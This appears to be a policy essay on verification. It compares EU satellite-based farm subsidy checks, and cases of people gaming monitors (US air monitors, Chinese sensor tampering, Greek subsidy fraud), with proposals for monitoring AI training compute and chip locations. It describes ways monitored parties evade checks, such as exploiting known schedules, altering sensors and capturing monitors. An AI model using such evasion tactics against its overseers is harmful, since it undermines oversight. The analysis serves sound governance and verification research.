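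Many farms are exempt even from this. The 2025 law extended the exemption for farms of up to 10 hectares to other small recipients, although the standards still apply to them. Farms of up to 30 hectares are exempt from checks and penalties on crop rotation. Farmers in the simplified payment scheme for small farms, which pays at most €3,000 a year, no longer have to meet the conditionality standards. The legislators' reason was that small farms are most of the EU's farms but manage a limited area, so the checks cost a lot and protect little land. That is a fair argument about land area, but it does not help protect a stream that runs past twenty small farms.

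The 2025 law also tries to reduce visits to the larger farms. Countries may drop on-the-spot checks, including remote ones, for conditions that the AMS monitors, because legislators considered checking twice redundant. If a farm has already had one check in a year, the country should avoid selecting it for another where possible, unless the EU's money is at risk. This must not reduce the overall level of checks. Agriland reported that the Commission expected the whole package, most of which does not concern inspections, to save farmers up to €1.6 billion a year and national administrations more than €200 million.

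Inspectors don't need to visit a farm to check a condition that the satellite images already settle. But an inspector who comes to look at a mown meadow may also notice a leaking pipe. If inspectors visit only to settle specific questions, they will find fewer problems that nobody thought to ask about. The yearly quality assessment won't make up for this, since it sends people to farms only when the images aren't good enough.

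### Where to send the inspectors

Suppose the invented country from the error calculations can make 1,000 visits a year. It has a million parcels, of which 20,000 break a rule that satellites can check. The software flags 47,400 parcels, 18,000 of them correctly, and approves 2,000 that break the rule.

If the country sends inspectors to parcels at random, they will find about 20 breaches, including perhaps two that the software missed. That is few for a year's work, but only random visits can measure the base rate of breaches. They also treat farmers equally, so nobody can feel singled out.

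Sending the inspectors to flagged parcels would turn up about 380 breaches. But the agency can settle many of those cases with a photo, so it could learn most of the same information for less money.

Visits based on risk make more sense where the software cannot detect breaches. Suppose that 10% of parcels break a spraying rule and that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit. A thousand random visits would find about 100 breaches. If we borrow the Gujarat ratio for this rather different purpose and assume that officials choose three times as well as chance, they would find about 300. But officials learn only about the places they already suspect. A farm with a good reputation may never get a visit, and an official with a grudge can use risk analysis to justify inspecting a farm.

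If inspectors visit only the unclear cases, each visit answers a question that is delaying a farmer's payment. But 1,000 visits would reach only one in fifty of the 50,000 inconclusive parcels in the example. The software and cloud cover would in effect determine which farms were visited, often hill farms with tiny plots. Inspectors would never visit the 2,000 breaches that the software approved.

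A farm agency could reasonably use photos for most unclear cases, keep perhaps a fifth of its visits random, and leave the rest to experienced staff, mainly for conditions that satellites can't check. That share is a guess, and it should be larger when the agency knows little about how often people break a rule. It could shrink after a few years of results.

Resident inspectors, who stay at one site, are the most thorough option but impractical for farms. The Commission estimates that each check takes an administration eight hours, so five full-time staff can make about 1,000 visits a year, while five residents could watch only five farms. Residents are more practical where a few large sites matter more than all the others, as with the biggest data centres, or where a few companies do, as in AI development. Someone who is there every day learns what normal looks like, hears what people are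 worried about, and can ask a question before a small problem becomes a breach.

Resident inspectors can also become friends with the people they inspect, and the Dutch grant officials show that long acquaintance can bias judgement. The Gujarat auditors show that being paid by the people under inspection can bias it too. A verifier that uses residents would do well to pay them from a central fund, move them to another site every few years, and have a colleague repeat a random sample of their work.

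## Anticipating how monitored parties adapt

People who work alongside a resident inspector learn what the inspector looks for, and they can study satellites and software too. Whether they use what they learn to cheat depends partly on how much they would gain by succeeding and lose by failing.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a claimant can gain an amount g from a false claim, and the agency detects such claims with probability p. If the agency catches the claimant, the gain is lost and the claimant pays a fine F. On average, the false claim earns

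(1 − p) × g − p × F

Cheating stops paying when this falls below zero, which happens when

F > g × (1 − p) / p

To deter cheating that gains €1,000, the fine has to exceed €19,000 if the chance of detection is 5%, about the share of farms that agencies used to check. If the chance is 90%, the fine only has to exceed €111.

But with no fine at all, cheating pays at any detection rate below 100%, and in this example a false claim earns €100 on average. A farmer who may withdraw an overclaim after a warning therefore loses nothing by making one and gains whenever the system misses it.

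Farmers can also learn which false claims go undetected, because the software's misses aren't random. If it overlooks a strip this year because the strip is narrow, it will probably overlook it next year too. Suppose a farmer falsely claims ten strips worth €100 each, and the software detects nine. The farmer withdraws those and keeps €100. The next year the farmer claims only the tenth strip. The software is as good as before, but this farmer's chance of detection has fallen from 90% to almost nothing.

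A few random inspections would make overclaiming risky again, because farmers can't withdraw a claim once the agency has announced an on-the-spot check. Suppose the agency inspects 5% of farms before it sends any warnings, and fines every false claim it finds. A €1,000 overclaim then succeeds only if no inspector comes and the software misses it, which happens 9.5% of the time. To deter it, the fine has to exceed €1,900, a tenth of the fine needed with the old checks alone. If the agency inspects only 1% of farms, the fine has to exceed €9,900. A country that drops on-the-spot checks for monitored conditions, as the law now allows, loses this protection.

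### Do farmers take the bet?

Direct evidence is scarce, because a successful bet looks exactly like an honest claim. The indirect evidence suggests that most farmers don't take it.

Ireland sent far fewer satellite notices in 2025 than in 2023. If farmers had learned that false claims carried no penalty, the number would more likely have risen. But the drop could have other causes. For example, once the department has removed a shed from the register, the software should not flag it again.

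The EU auditors' error rate for most direct payments is better evidence. It has stayed below 2%, and large-scale betting would probably have pushed it up. Small-scale betting might not have, because 2% of the €38 billion the EU spent on area-based direct payments in 2018 is about €760 million.

The bet also puts more money at risk than the formula suggests, because an agency can reclaim payments from earlier years too. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, farmers remain responsible for making correct claims, and a deliberately false claim can be a crime.

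An agency could track where false claims occur to test whether farmers are betting that the software will miss them. If farmers were learning from the software's mistakes, false claims would gradually shift to small and narrow plots, where it misses most. The agency would have to compare the original claims, before any corrections. Farmers correct errors they are warned about, so the remaining errors would cluster on those plots even if no one were betting.

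### Clean air on measurement days

The clearest evidence that people behave better while somebody is measuring comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on small particles in the air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and it may lose federal money for roads. Most monitors draw air through a filter that staff must collect and send to a laboratory, so many sites save money by measuring only every sixth day. The EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

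Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution at 1,193 of these sites on measurement days and on the other five days. The satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution on measurement days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Pollution has no natural six-day cycle, so the monitoring calendar is the obvious explanation, and Zou tested it in several ways. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. When the EPA retired a site, the gap there closed because pollution rose on the former measurement days.

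The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. When the level had been well below the limit, there was no gap. So the monitors were least reliable in places close to breaking the rule, where accuracy matters most.

Zou doubts that factories arranged this among themselves, since they don't normally see last month's readings. Local governments see the readings, face the penalties, and can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy on bad-air days. They were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a measurement day. That accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't explain the whole gap, but it does show that officials responded to the measurement schedule.

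Officials can also affect whether a monitor is running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for strategic shutdowns among more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

More frequent measurement helps. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been chance, although Zou did find a response at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so the six-day schedule saved about $12 million a year across the roughly 600 sites that used it. Random dates would have been another solution, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because it was easier to administer.

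Sentinel-2's five-day timetable is also public. This matters less for farms because most breaches can't be hidden that quickly. A farmer who removes grass, for example, can't put it back before the next pass. Grazing is different, since a farmer could let cattle into a protected meadow on Monday and take them out on Thursday. A verifier that measures on a known schedule should therefore ask how quickly somebody could hide a breach and then resume it.

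### Altering the reading

A monitored party that runs the instrument may find it easier to change the readings than its behaviour. China has required its larger polluters to install sensors in their chimneys and publish the readings every hour. In July 2014 it tightened the limit on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants. In most regions the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, but in polluted and populous "key regions" it fell to 50.

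*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared plants' emissions reports with satellite measurements of SO2. The reports came from 256 plants in four provinces. A satellite can't separate neighbouring chimneys, so the comparison used 35 plants that each made up at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

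Where the new limit was moderate, the two measures roughly agreed. Reported concentrations fell by 33 log points (about 28%), and the satellite measure fell by 21 (about 19%). A smaller drop in the satellite measure is expected because it also includes gas from other nearby sources. In the key regions, reported concentrations fell by 51 log points (about 40%), but the satellite measure didn't fall at all.

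That result is suspicious but doesn't prove falsification. Judging by the number of monthly readings, only about seven of the 35 plants were in the key regions, and the satellite estimate is uncertain by nearly 20 log points either way. But if the satellite measure had followed the reports as closely as it did elsewhere, it would have fallen by about 33 log points, well outside that range. Instead of falsifying the readings, the plants may have moved production to boilers without sensors, so that accurate readings added up to a misleading total. In either case, the sensors gave too favourable a picture.

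Another sign of trouble in the key regions was that some plants stopped supplying data for a few weeks, reported that their pollution controls weren't working properly, and then came back with much better figures. The authorities had also historically set a lower penalty (F in the formula) for falsifying data than for exceeding the limit. A plant that had exceeded the limit therefore faced a smaller penalty if an inspector could prove that it had altered its data but not how much it had emitted.

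Even so, nearly half the plants in the key regions were still reporting readings above the new limit in June 2016. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have grown as compliance became harder.

### Claiming land that belongs to somebody else

The largest farm fraud case of recent years depended on whether claimants owned or rented their land, which satellites don't record. An Athens court convicted 57 people of fraud in July 2026 at the request of the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. Most of them had claimed pasture in the Kastoria region of northern Greece but were based in Crete, a thousand kilometres away. According to EPPO's *Greece* (2026), they didn't own or rent the land, and nobody had farmed it. They received up to €1.74 million between 2019 and 2022.

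They obtained it through the "national reserve", a pool of payment entitlements meant mainly for young and new farmers. An earlier announcement, EPPO's *Greece* (2025), describes the wider scheme that prosecutors allege. People claimed to own or rent pasture that was mostly public land set aside for herders with no pasture of their own. In later years, up to 2024, they declared animals they didn't have and so were allocated public grazing land, which let them keep their entitlements.

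Satellite monitoring mostly didn't fail in the cases that led to convictions, because it wasn't compulsory until 2023 and Greece wasn't among the early users in 2019. The paying agency, OPEKEPE, had to rely on its register of parcels, the claimants' documents and on-the-spot checks. These were weak, and iefimerida's *Brussels Demands over 400 million from Greece Over Faulty Farm Subsidy Controls* reports that a Commission audit covering the financial years 2016 to 2023 found faults in both the register and the inspections.

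A working AMS would probably have caught only part of the fraud. Its general checks cover the state and use of the land but can't show who has the right to a field. A Sentinel image of a pasture looks the same whether the claimant rents it legally or has never been there.

Some of the lies were visible from above, though. Several claimants had declared wild olive trees, which can't survive the cold at that altitude, and crop-recognition software might have flagged them. But the strongest evidence was in property records. Most of the supposed owners had declared the plots to the authorities only after the subsidy applications went in, and most later removed them. Comparing the declaration dates in one database with the application dates in another would have raised suspicion without any satellite.

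Human inspectors didn't stop the fraud either. Inspection reports on several of the pastures were evidence at the trial, and the EPPO is considering whether three OPEKEPE officials who allegedly carried out those inspections committed crimes. On 16 July 2026 the EPPO indicted another 22 people, including four sitting members of parliament and a former president of OPEKEPE, over acts allegedly committed in 2021. It alleges that officials interfered with inspections, hid findings and changed data after the compulsory checks. The defendants are presumed innocent. The EPPO dropped the allegations against seven other members of parliament for lack of evidence.

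On 1 September a European prosecutor asked a court to convict 22 more claimants, mostly from Crete, according to Παπαφώτης (2026), in *ΟΠΕΚΕΠΕ*. The prosecutor argues that they neither had the land nor farmed it (News.gr, *ΟΠΕΚΕΠΕ*, 2026). Investigations into other years are continuing. The total damage is uncertain. *4 Greek MPs charged over multimillion EU farm fraud scandal* (South China Morning Post, 2026) puts it at more than US$22.5 million, while *4 Greek lawmakers indicted by EU prosecutors over farm subsidy fraud* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that it may run to hundreds of millions of euros.

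The sentences show how hard it is to deter this kind of fraud by punishing it afterwards. The 57 people received an average of about €30,000 each. The court gave them suspended prison terms of one to three years and fined 28 of them between €500 and €8,000. By the formula, a fine F deters a gain g only if the chance of detection p is above g / (g + F). If someone who gained €30,000 had to repay it and pay the largest fine, €8,000, the chance of detection would have to be at least 79% to deter them. A criminal record deters people too, but the chance of detection for an unchecked lease was probably far lower.

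The financial consequences for Greece were much larger. The EU imposed corrections of about €418 million for weak controls on area payments, and Greece is contesting them in court (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 1 August 2025*, 2025). But a correction takes money from the whole country, so an official who approved a false claim as a favour wouldn't have paid a noticeable share of it.

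Millet News' *Greece submits action plan to modernise OPEKEPE's farm aid system* describes a plan to repair the system with a new map of eligible land, electronic tags for sheep and goats, and checks of ownership claims against the national land registry. The tags and registry checks would provide information that the satellites did not. The European Court of Auditors' *Special report* on fraud in farm spending had already criticised the Commission for doing too little about illegal land grabbing and making too little use of new technology.

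### Keeping to the hours and driving faster

Sometimes people obey the rule being measured, but the rule's purpose still suffers. The United States limits lorry drivers' working hours because tired drivers cause accidents. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the government made electronic recording devices compulsory in nearly all long-distance lorries. It had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

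Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied what happened, using four million roadside inspections and all crashes that federal rules require to be recorded, from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small firms, which mostly installed the devices because of the new rule, with eight large firms that had installed them years earlier. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, firms with a single lorry committed 43% fewer violations of the working-hours rules but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding or following too closely.

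Most of these drivers earn more if they cover more miles. Suppose a route takes twelve hours at 50 miles an hour and the limit is eleven. With a paper logbook, the driver could take twelve hours and write down eleven. With the device, the driver has to average nearly 55 miles an hour or stop before the end of the route and lose pay.

The effect on crashes is less certain. Heavy Duty Trucking reports increases of 11.6% for independent drivers and 9% for firms with two to twenty lorries. According to the university's more cautious summary of the published study, small firms' crashes didn't fall and may have risen. Anything else that affected small and large firms differently in 2018 would distort the comparison, and the data cover less than nine months after the change. But there is no sign of the improvement the government expected.

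The devices improved compliance with the working-hours rules. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the change, and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly. If the government had judged the policy only by compliance with those rules, it would have declared it a success.

Farm rules are prone to the same problem. Earliest mowing dates are usually set to protect birds or flowers. A farmer can wait until the first permitted day and then mow from the edges inwards, which traps young birds in the last patch of long grass. The satellite data would still show full compliance, so somebody has to count the birds to find out whether the rule protects them.

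### When automation made reports more honest

China's air quality figures became much more reliable when the central government automated them. Cities used to collect the readings from their own monitoring stations and send them to Beijing, which didn't verify them. Local leaders' careers depended partly on clean air, so they had reason to leave out bad hours or report lower pollution numbers. From 2012 the government connected the stations to a national network that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

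In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations in 123 cities that switched on different dates. On average, the reported concentration of coarse particles jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after the switch and stayed higher. That was 35% of the average reported afterwards, so the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite readings didn't jump, so the air hadn't changed. The switch changed who received the data and how fast, but not the instruments for these particles.

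Greenstone and colleagues could make a separate estimate for 74 cities, and 33 of them showed clear signs of underreporting. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The new system made cheating harder in several ways. A station now had to supply at least 20 hours of readings for a valid daily figure, up from 12, which left less room to drop the high ones. The system also sent an alert if a station's readings didn't fit those of its neighbours.

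But local officials adapted to this system too. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the numbers became implausibly good. In 2016 the central government therefore took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that they wouldn't become too close to any local government.

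The cities got round this by hiring the firms for other work. The chance that a city gave a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings didn't. Cities also punished fewer air pollution offences by companies within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station.

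Fisman and colleagues roughly calculate that these deals undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform in the cities that made them. The size of the effect is uncertain because cities didn't sign the contracts at random, but they expect that this makes their estimate too low. Paying the monitors from a central fund, as the trial with auditors in Gujarat did, is evidently not enough if the monitored party can pay them for something else. A ban on other contracts between them would close that gap, but it might discourage good firms from bidding.

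### Who controls the sensor, and who checks it

The cases differ in who controlled the measurement, and in whether anybody with authority regularly compared it with something else.

| Case | Who ran the measurement | Other evidence at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US air monitors, six-day calendar | Mostly local and state agencies | Satellite data, which researchers used later | Cleaner air on measurement days |
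| Chinese power plants, key regions | The plants | Satellite data, which researchers used later | Reports improved, satellite data didn't |
| Chinese city monitors after automation | Cities, with live data to the centre | Neighbouring stations, compared automatically | Much more honest reports |
| The same monitors after 2016 | Private firms that also worked for cities | Satellite data, which researchers used later | Part of the gain lost |
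| Greek pasture claims, 2019–2022 | The paying agency | Property records, which prosecutors used later | The agency paid false claims |
| US lorry drivers' hours | A device that is hard to alter | Roadside inspections and crash records | Hours improved, safety didn't |

In four of the six cases, the people in charge didn't routinely use evidence that could have exposed the problem. The satellite data had been available for years before economists compared them with the official figures. The comparison is inexpensive, and Karplus and colleagues suggest that governments could use it to alert them to major manipulation. A satellite reading that covers 35 kilometres around a chimney is too imprecise to justify a fine, but it is a good reason to send an inspector.

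The lorry drivers are the exception. Their hours records were mostly accurate, so a second source would have added little. No one regularly checked whether the rule was serving its purpose, though the crash records made that possible.

Farm monitoring starts from a strong position because neither the farmer nor the paying agency controls the Sentinel-2 satellites or can tamper with their sensors. Farmers do control the geotagged photos, which makes the photos weaker evidence, but an agency can compare them with the satellite data. If a photo shows a mown meadow on 30 August and the vegetation index is still 0.8 a week later, either the photo or the index is wrong. An AI developer that runs its own data centre and keeps its own logs would have much more control over the evidence than a farmer does.

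The agency is the weaker point because it sets the thresholds and stores the results. If officials change a verdict after the check, as prosecutors allege happened in Greece, good satellite data does not help. Sentinel images are free, so an outside body could rerun the analysis for a random sample of parcels and compare its verdicts with the payments. That body would have to choose the sample itself, and the agency would have to record every change to a verdict and who made it.

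Rerunning the analysis on the same images would expose altered verdicts but not false leases, because the images don't show whether a lease is genuine. To catch false leases, the agency needs records that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a land registry or tax returns. A claimant can still falsify these, as the supposed landowners in Kastoria tried to do, but it is much harder to maintain a lie that has to match several records, with the right dates in each.

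## Monitoring AI computing power

A data centre's owner controls most of the evidence about what happens inside it, much as Chinese power plants controlled the sensors in their own chimneys. A government that wants to limit the training of large AI models therefore needs evidence that the owner can't easily alter. Researchers have proposed several ways to get it, with steps similar to those of farm monitoring. So far governments have made real progress only on the simplest kind of rule, which covers where the chips are.

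### Looking inside a data centre

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring training through the traces it could leave on these chips. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

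Inspectors would then pick chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each snapshot. Together they would check that training according to the transcript produces that snapshot. If the developer has no valid transcript, somebody may have used the chip for an unreported run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them without inspectors knowing.

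Random inspection works better for chips than it did for farms. An inspector who visits one farm in twenty learns nothing about the other nineteen, but a large training run would leave snapshots on every chip it used. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and used 5,000 of them for a forbidden run (all figures in the worked examples here are invented). If inspectors pick 90 chips at random, the chance that none of them took part is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If the run used only 500 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 920 to be equally sure of finding one that took part. Both calculations assume that every chip kept its snapshot and that the inspectors have a complete list of chips.

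In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to combine verification methods so that one could make up for another's weaknesses. They describe six layers. Security features in the chip can record what it does. Outside the chip, network taps can copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors can measure quantities such as power use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

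They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start with them, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems. For example, the countries involved would need a way to check that a chip's manufacturer hadn't hidden a weakness in it.

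*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues in an Oxford-led group, emphasizes the use of a facility that both sides trust. In one of its schemes, data centres would install simple devices built only for verification. The countries would also set up a separate data centre and check its hardware and software together. This shared data centre could then examine confidential records from either side without revealing them to the other. The group judged that countries couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort.

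### Rules that leave a measurable trace

The table sorts possible rules on AI by whether they are monitorable, as EU law does with farm payment conditions.

| Rule | Possible evidence | Can a verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip must stay in a permitted country | Signal delays, inspections | Roughly, with existing technology |
| A site may not draw more than a certain amount of power | Meters, satellite images of cooling and electrical equipment | Yes, if the site is known |
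| A training run may not exceed a certain number of operations | Chip snapshots, transcripts, power readings | Only roughly today |
| The training data may not include certain material | Transcripts, repeating part of the training | Perhaps later, if the developer cooperates |
| The model may not exceed a certain score on a test | Running the test on the model | Perhaps later, if the developer cooperates |
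| The model must be safe or serve a peaceful purpose | Nothing that settles the question | No |

Power use and computation are related, but a power reading may not settle whether a run was legal. Suppose a treaty allows 10²⁵ operations per run, and a meter shows that 10,000 chips worked for 30 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ at full speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30% of full speed, the run used about 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations and was legal, while at 50% it used 1.3 × 10²⁵ and was illegal. The meter reading can't distinguish these cases, just as satellite photos can't show whether a farmer mowed before the deadline if clouds hid the field for the fortnight around it. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's normal speed and power use as an unsolved research problem.

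Monitoring computing power doesn't reveal a model's purpose. According to Shavit, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and at most the code and data differ. Even a verifier who could read the code might not know what the owner planned to do with the model. Testing a model's behaviour can give some evidence about its safety, but that is a different method with its own errors.

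Rules on the use of AI are harder to monitor through chips than rules on training. A service with many millions of users needs a lot of computing power, so a verifier could at least see that something large was running. But once a model exists, people can copy its weights without anyone noticing, and smaller computers may be enough to run it. Shavit therefore focused on the creation of dangerous models. This approach misses small training runs and later adjustments to existing models, which can also cause harm.

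Limits on computation also have the same weakness as mowing dates, because both stand in for something harder to measure. More computation has generally led to more capable models, but nobody can reliably predict a particular model's abilities from the number of operations used to train it. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules and verifying compliance as separate problems. A verifier could show that everyone obeyed a limit of 10²⁵ operations even though a run just below it had produced a dangerous model.

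### Finding out where the chips are

Monitoring the location of chips has advanced furthest because the United States already has a rule to enforce. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, explained why smuggling is hard to stop. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and most of this happens outside the United States. By one estimate, smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

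Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of checking a chip's location. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, for instance, weren't secure enough.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The server also has to verify that the right chip replied, usually using a secret key stored on the chip.

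A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. In farm monitoring terms, a quick reply to a ping from Singapore can mark a chip green, but otherwise the chip stays yellow. Marking it red would require other evidence, such as a quick reply to a server near Shenzhen.

Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has built software that works this way, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. At first customers could choose whether to install it, but in December 2026 Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

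Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require some way to check the location of exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Farm agencies could ask the Commission's own scientists what a satellite can detect, whereas Congress relies partly on the companies it wants to regulate to learn whether chip tracking is feasible.

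In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. The amendment would let the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, declarations by trusted companies, pings and other methods. The methods could vary by region or company, depending on the risk. The rules wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, and the department could waive them if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

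By early December the proposals were close to a vote. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of these bills, because Newsroom America listed it among three candidates in November.

Even a reliable location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Satellite images had the same limitation in the Greek pasture fraud.

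### Declared runs and unlisted chips

For compute monitoring, the equivalent of a declared parcel would be a declared training run or other large computing task, including its location, the chips used and the amount of computation. The equivalent of the parcel register would be a list of chips and data centres. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended combining delay-based location checks with a central chip registry. A farm agency can build its register from aerial photographs without the farmer's help, but aerial photographs don't show how many chips are inside a building.

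Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For AI, the second check matters at least as much as the first, but farm agencies hardly need it, because unclaimed land earns no subsidy.

Undeclared computing can take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. In a known one, the verifier can compare the total computation done with the amount declared. Suppose the verifier estimates from power readings that a site did 100 units of computation in a month, but the declared jobs add up to 97. If the readings are accurate only to within 5%, the verifier can't tell whether the missing 3 units are measurement error or an undeclared job. In a very large data centre, 3% of the capacity may be enough for a forbidden run.

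A similar calculation can reveal hidden sites. If factories have shipped 1,000,000 chips and the owners can account for 985,000, then 15,000 are missing. Breakdowns and bad records explain some of the gap, but 15,000 chips are easily enough for the large-scale use that concerns Baker and colleagues, which they define as thousands of chips for several months. An error rate of 1.5% would be good for farm payments, but with chips that 1.5% could be the entire violation.

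Satellites can help find large data centres because these need a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of such sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers. Images can help show roughly how much computing a country could do, but not which jobs it ran.

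Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023, and many lacked the security features the plan needs. A government might not be able to add those features or even find the chips. A new chip register would therefore be like a farm map with many fields missing, and inspectors would be unable to check small runs on old chips for years.

### A thousand false alarms for nine violations

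Few developers would break a well-known limit, so the base-rate problem in farm monitoring would be much worse in AI monitoring. Suppose that companies and governments run 100,000 large computing jobs a year, that 10 of them break the limit, and that a detector catches 90% of the violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other jobs. It would flag 9 violations and about 1,000 permitted jobs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would identify a real violation.

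A second review could make the result usable. If specialists looked at all 1,009 flagged jobs, about twenty a week, and kept 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms, about 8 violations and 10 false alarms would remain.

| Stage | Violations | Permitted jobs | Share of cases that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large jobs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the detector | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
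| After the second review | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |

With eighteen cases left, inspectors could visit each site and interview the staff. But each of the two stages has already missed one of the ten violations, and every further review that can wrongly drop a case will miss a few more.

The second review works this well only if its mistakes differ from the detector's. Suppose the detector confuses a weather simulation with AI training because both use many chips for a long time. Reviewers who look at the same power readings will probably make the same mistake. If they fail to dismiss 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 100 permitted jobs remain flagged alongside the 8 violations. The agency would do better to give the reviewers different evidence, such as the job's code or the records of another company that supplied the data. Farm agencies do the same when they follow up a doubtful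 satellite reading with a photo.

Adding monitoring methods can also increase false alarms. Suppose six methods each falsely flag 1% of permitted jobs, independently of each other, and the verifier investigates every job that any of them flags. The false alarm rate rises to 5.9%, or about 5,900 jobs a year. If each method catches only half of the violations, again independently, the six together would catch 98%. The verifier has to decide whether to investigate after one flag or only when two methods agree, which would reduce false alarms but miss more violations.

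A higher reporting threshold would reduce false alarms without adding work for reviewers. If only 1,000 jobs a year were large enough to report and all 10 violations were among them, the same detector would produce 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones without any second review. But violators could keep their jobs just below the threshold. Paying agencies face a similar choice with small plots, though small plots, unlike small computing jobs, can't add up to something dangerous.

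### Estimating errors when nobody knows the truth

A compute verifier could copy the EU's yearly quality assessment by fully reviewing a random sample of jobs, including their code, data and logs. That would measure the rate of false alarms fairly well, since the detector from the example should raise about ten false alarms in a sample of 1,000 jobs.

Missed violations would be even harder to measure than on farms. If 10 of 100,000 jobs were violations, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about nine times out of ten, so it would usually reveal no misses even if the detector missed every violation.

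One solution is to stage violations. Suppose a cooperating company secretly runs 200 test jobs with false declarations and the monitoring staff catch 180. The catch rate is then about 90%, give or take four percentage points. The jobs would have to be short, since nobody can afford to stage 200 large training runs. The tests would also show only how well the system detects violations the testers thought of. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which a hired team tries to defeat the system, because anyone with a serious motive will look for weaknesses.

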